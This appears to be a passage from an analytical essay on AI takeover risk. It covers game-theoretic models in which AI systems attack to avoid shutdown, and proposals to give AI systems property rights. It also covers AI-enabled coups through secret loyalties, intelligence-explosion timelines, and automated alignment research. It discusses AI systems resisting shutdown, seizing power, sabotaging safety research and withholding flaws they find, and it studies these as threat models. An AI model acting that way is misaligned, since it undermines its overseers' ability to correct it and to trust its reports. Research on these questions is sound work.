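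Even in the middle range, a system might do better by trading than by using force. War would use up its resources, and people would fight back with the AI systems still under their control and might find allies among rival systems. Bales cites research suggesting that trade between two countries makes them less likely to fight each other. Trade with many others can make war more likely, since a country with other suppliers depends less on any one of them. Having many AI systems could therefore offer people more allies but also give each system less reason to keep the peace with people.

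### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein want the law to make trade a better choice than conflict. They focus on "moderately powerful" systems, which are roughly human-level in ability, give or take a wide margin. If a company has a system that shares only 40 per cent of its goals and can build one that shares 80 per cent, it has good reason to retrain the first system or switch it off, and that gives the system reason to strike first.

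They model this as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. If people switch a system off, that counts as an attack.

| | AI systems attack | AI systems leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| **People leave AI systems alone** | People 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though both would have preferred peace. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening a system with punishment would not help, because it already expects its owner to shut it down. Simply promising not to shut it down would not help either, because people might break the promise once it became inconvenient.

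Salib and Goldstein propose giving human-level AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. A system might then supply a cancer treatment in return for computing time to use as it liked. Courts can enforce small bargains like this, unlike a promise never to attack. Each bargain makes both sides better off, so peace becomes more valuable the longer it lasts.

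Suppose trade raises the value of peace from 3,000 to 6,000 for each side. Attacking a peaceful partner still brings 5,000, which is now less than peace does. But attacking is still the best response to an attack, so staying peaceful is the better choice only if the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If trade makes peace worth 10,000, that threshold falls to about 17 per cent. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights would itself help to build confidence between the two sides, by showing that people intended to cooperate.

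Trade could remain worthwhile after AI systems became better than people at everything. If a machine can repair a server in a minute but could spend that minute on work worth $100 to it, hiring a person who charges $50 for the repair saves it $50, even if the person takes an hour. This is comparative advantage, the reason a busy surgeon who types quickly may still employ a typist. However, this protects people only if they don't need the resource the machine is short of. A machine short of computer chips could pay people in electricity, but if it were short of electricity, it might prefer to cut off their supply.

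The most questionable part of the model is the 5,000 that the AI systems would get from attacking peaceful people. That figure makes sense only if a surprise attack would usually succeed. If an attack had a 20 per cent chance of winning 5,000 and otherwise won nothing, it would be worth 1,000 on average, less than the 3,000 from peace. There would then be no prisoner's dilemma, and peace might hold without any new rights. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would give different games, and say they chose this game partly because it is the hardest to resolve.

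The property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose for AI systems could let a system buy computers and influence until it was strong enough to attack without fear of losing. They reply that, without rights, conflict with such a system was practically certain anyway, so at worst the rights would delay it. They would also make the rights conditional on good behaviour, and would not give AI systems comprehensive privacy or let them copy or improve themselves freely. But if a human-level system would have stayed peaceful because it expected to lose, letting it accumulate wealth could create a new danger.

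### Loyal machines and human coups

Most of these proposals are meant for AI systems with goals of their own. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a different danger, which would come from systems that did exactly what they were told. Seizing a country by force has always required the help of many people. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to remove the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. They formally commanded the army and the security service, but officers refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Obedient AI systems could do the work of the soldiers, officials and technicians who might otherwise refuse.

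This danger doesn't require superintelligence, because the machines only have to be as good at these jobs as the people they replace. They also don't have to replace everyone. If a coup needs 1,000 people and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of refusing or exposing the plan, the chance that they all go along with it is about 37 per cent. If machines take over 900 of the positions, that chance rises to about 90 per cent. A commenter on *How dangerous is human-level AI?* suggests that someone with few robots could put them only in the critical positions.

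Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which a small group could get such help. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems personally loyal to the leader. Someone at an AI company could train systems to have a secret loyalty, which would remain after the government or army had adopted them. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves. The suggested safeguards include training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, having outsiders audit them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the best systems.

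Some of these safeguards conflict with the usual advice for preventing an AI takeover. People who fear machines with their own goals want systems that accept correction and obey their operators, while those who fear coups want systems that sometimes refuse orders. A system could satisfy both groups by refusing to take part in anything illegal but never resisting shutdown. An army of such systems would at least refuse to fight for a dictator, although the dictator might retrain it.

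A human coup could also make an AI takeover easier. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them, and could not easily use other people to keep the systems under control. If the systems turned out to have goals of their own, they would already control the army.

### How long would AI stay at human level?

People would have less time to learn from small failures if AI stayed near human level for only a few months. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen once AI could do all the work of developing better AI, even if nobody added computer chips. More efficient software would let more automated researchers run on the same chips, and they could improve the software further. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each later one takes more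 work.

A simplified calculation shows how these two effects compete. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, and each doubling also doubles the number of automated researchers.

| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for the second doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 4.5 months | just under 2 years |
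| Twice as much | 6 months | 5 years |
| 2.5 times as much | 7.5 months | almost 17 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. They could take two years if each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the last, or seventeen if each needs more. Forethought finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which suggests progress would accelerate. It estimates that the efficiency of language models has doubled about every six months. But companies were also buying many more chips during those years, so some of the software progress may have come from larger experiments.

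Forethought recognises that a fixed supply of chips would limit how many experiments the systems could run at once, and that training each new generation of models can take months. It expects better software to ease both problems, since more efficient methods make experiments and training faster.

The philosopher David Thorstad is more sceptical. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* he argues that good ideas become harder to find and that one slow step can hold up the whole process. A well-known example of the first problem is that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But chip density doubled roughly 20 times over that period, so each doubling needed only about 15 per cent more research than the last. By the standard in the table, that would allow progress to accelerate. Thorstad's argument about slow steps is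 more convincing, because more researchers don't help much if they are all waiting for the same experiment to finish.

Past progress suggests that better software could shorten training runs. According to Forethought, OpenAI found that the computing needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. But developers can also use such savings to train larger systems, in which case each run may take as long as before.

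The human-level stage could therefore last only a few months, but slow experiments could make it much longer. Systems could also remain unable to do some ordinary jobs long after they became superhuman at AI research. People might then still think of AI as roughly human-level after the most important systems had passed that level.

### Asking human-level systems for help

A short human-level stage might be long enough if the systems themselves worked out how to align their successors. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a plan to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and use a vast amount of computing to scale up its work. The company aimed to solve the main technical problems of alignment within four years. With automated researchers, alignment research could speed up along with the rest of AI research.

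AI was doing part of this work by 2026. After the security incidents in July, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts for similar cases. At five minutes per transcript, a person would have needed nearly 400 working years to do this. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. But searching for a known kind of misbehaviour is much easier than working out how to make a more capable successor safe.

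The obvious objection is that people would be trusting the systems they were trying to check. If Claude had overlooked a serious incident among the 9.2 million transcripts, nobody could have read them all to find out. According to Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, one way a model could contribute to later harm is by altering the results of AI safety research. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's earlier models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe.

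Carlsmith separates whether a system can do a task from whether it tries its hardest. A system might be able to find a flaw in a safety method but not report it, either because it wanted the flaw to remain or because its training had rewarded reports that pleased people. Only the first would be a bid for power, but the flaw would remain in both cases.

Researchers can test for this when they already know the answer. They could hide 100 faults in a program, for example, and count how many the system reports. This works less well for the faults that matter most, because nobody can plant a kind of fault that people haven't thought of. It is harder still to check a claim that a method will keep working in systems more capable than any that exist. If the system making the claim is at human level, human researchers would have a good chance of understanding its argument, but they could not yet run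 the experiment that would settle the matter.

Carlsmith suggests giving some of the checking to systems that care only about the immediate task. Looking for a security hole in a program or judging whether an action is suspicious doesn't require long-term plans, so a system without such plans could do either and would have little reason to help another system seize power. But he also expects that restricting a superintelligence would take a lot of work at nearly its own level of ability. If people had to rely on other powerful agents for that work, those agents might cooperate against them.

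Whether the plan works also depends on what companies ask the systems to do, since an automated researcher can work on making AI safer or more capable. OpenAI promised its alignment plan 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Salib and Goldstein write that a significant part of the alignment team quit in May 2024 and argued that the company had gone back on its commitments to safety research.
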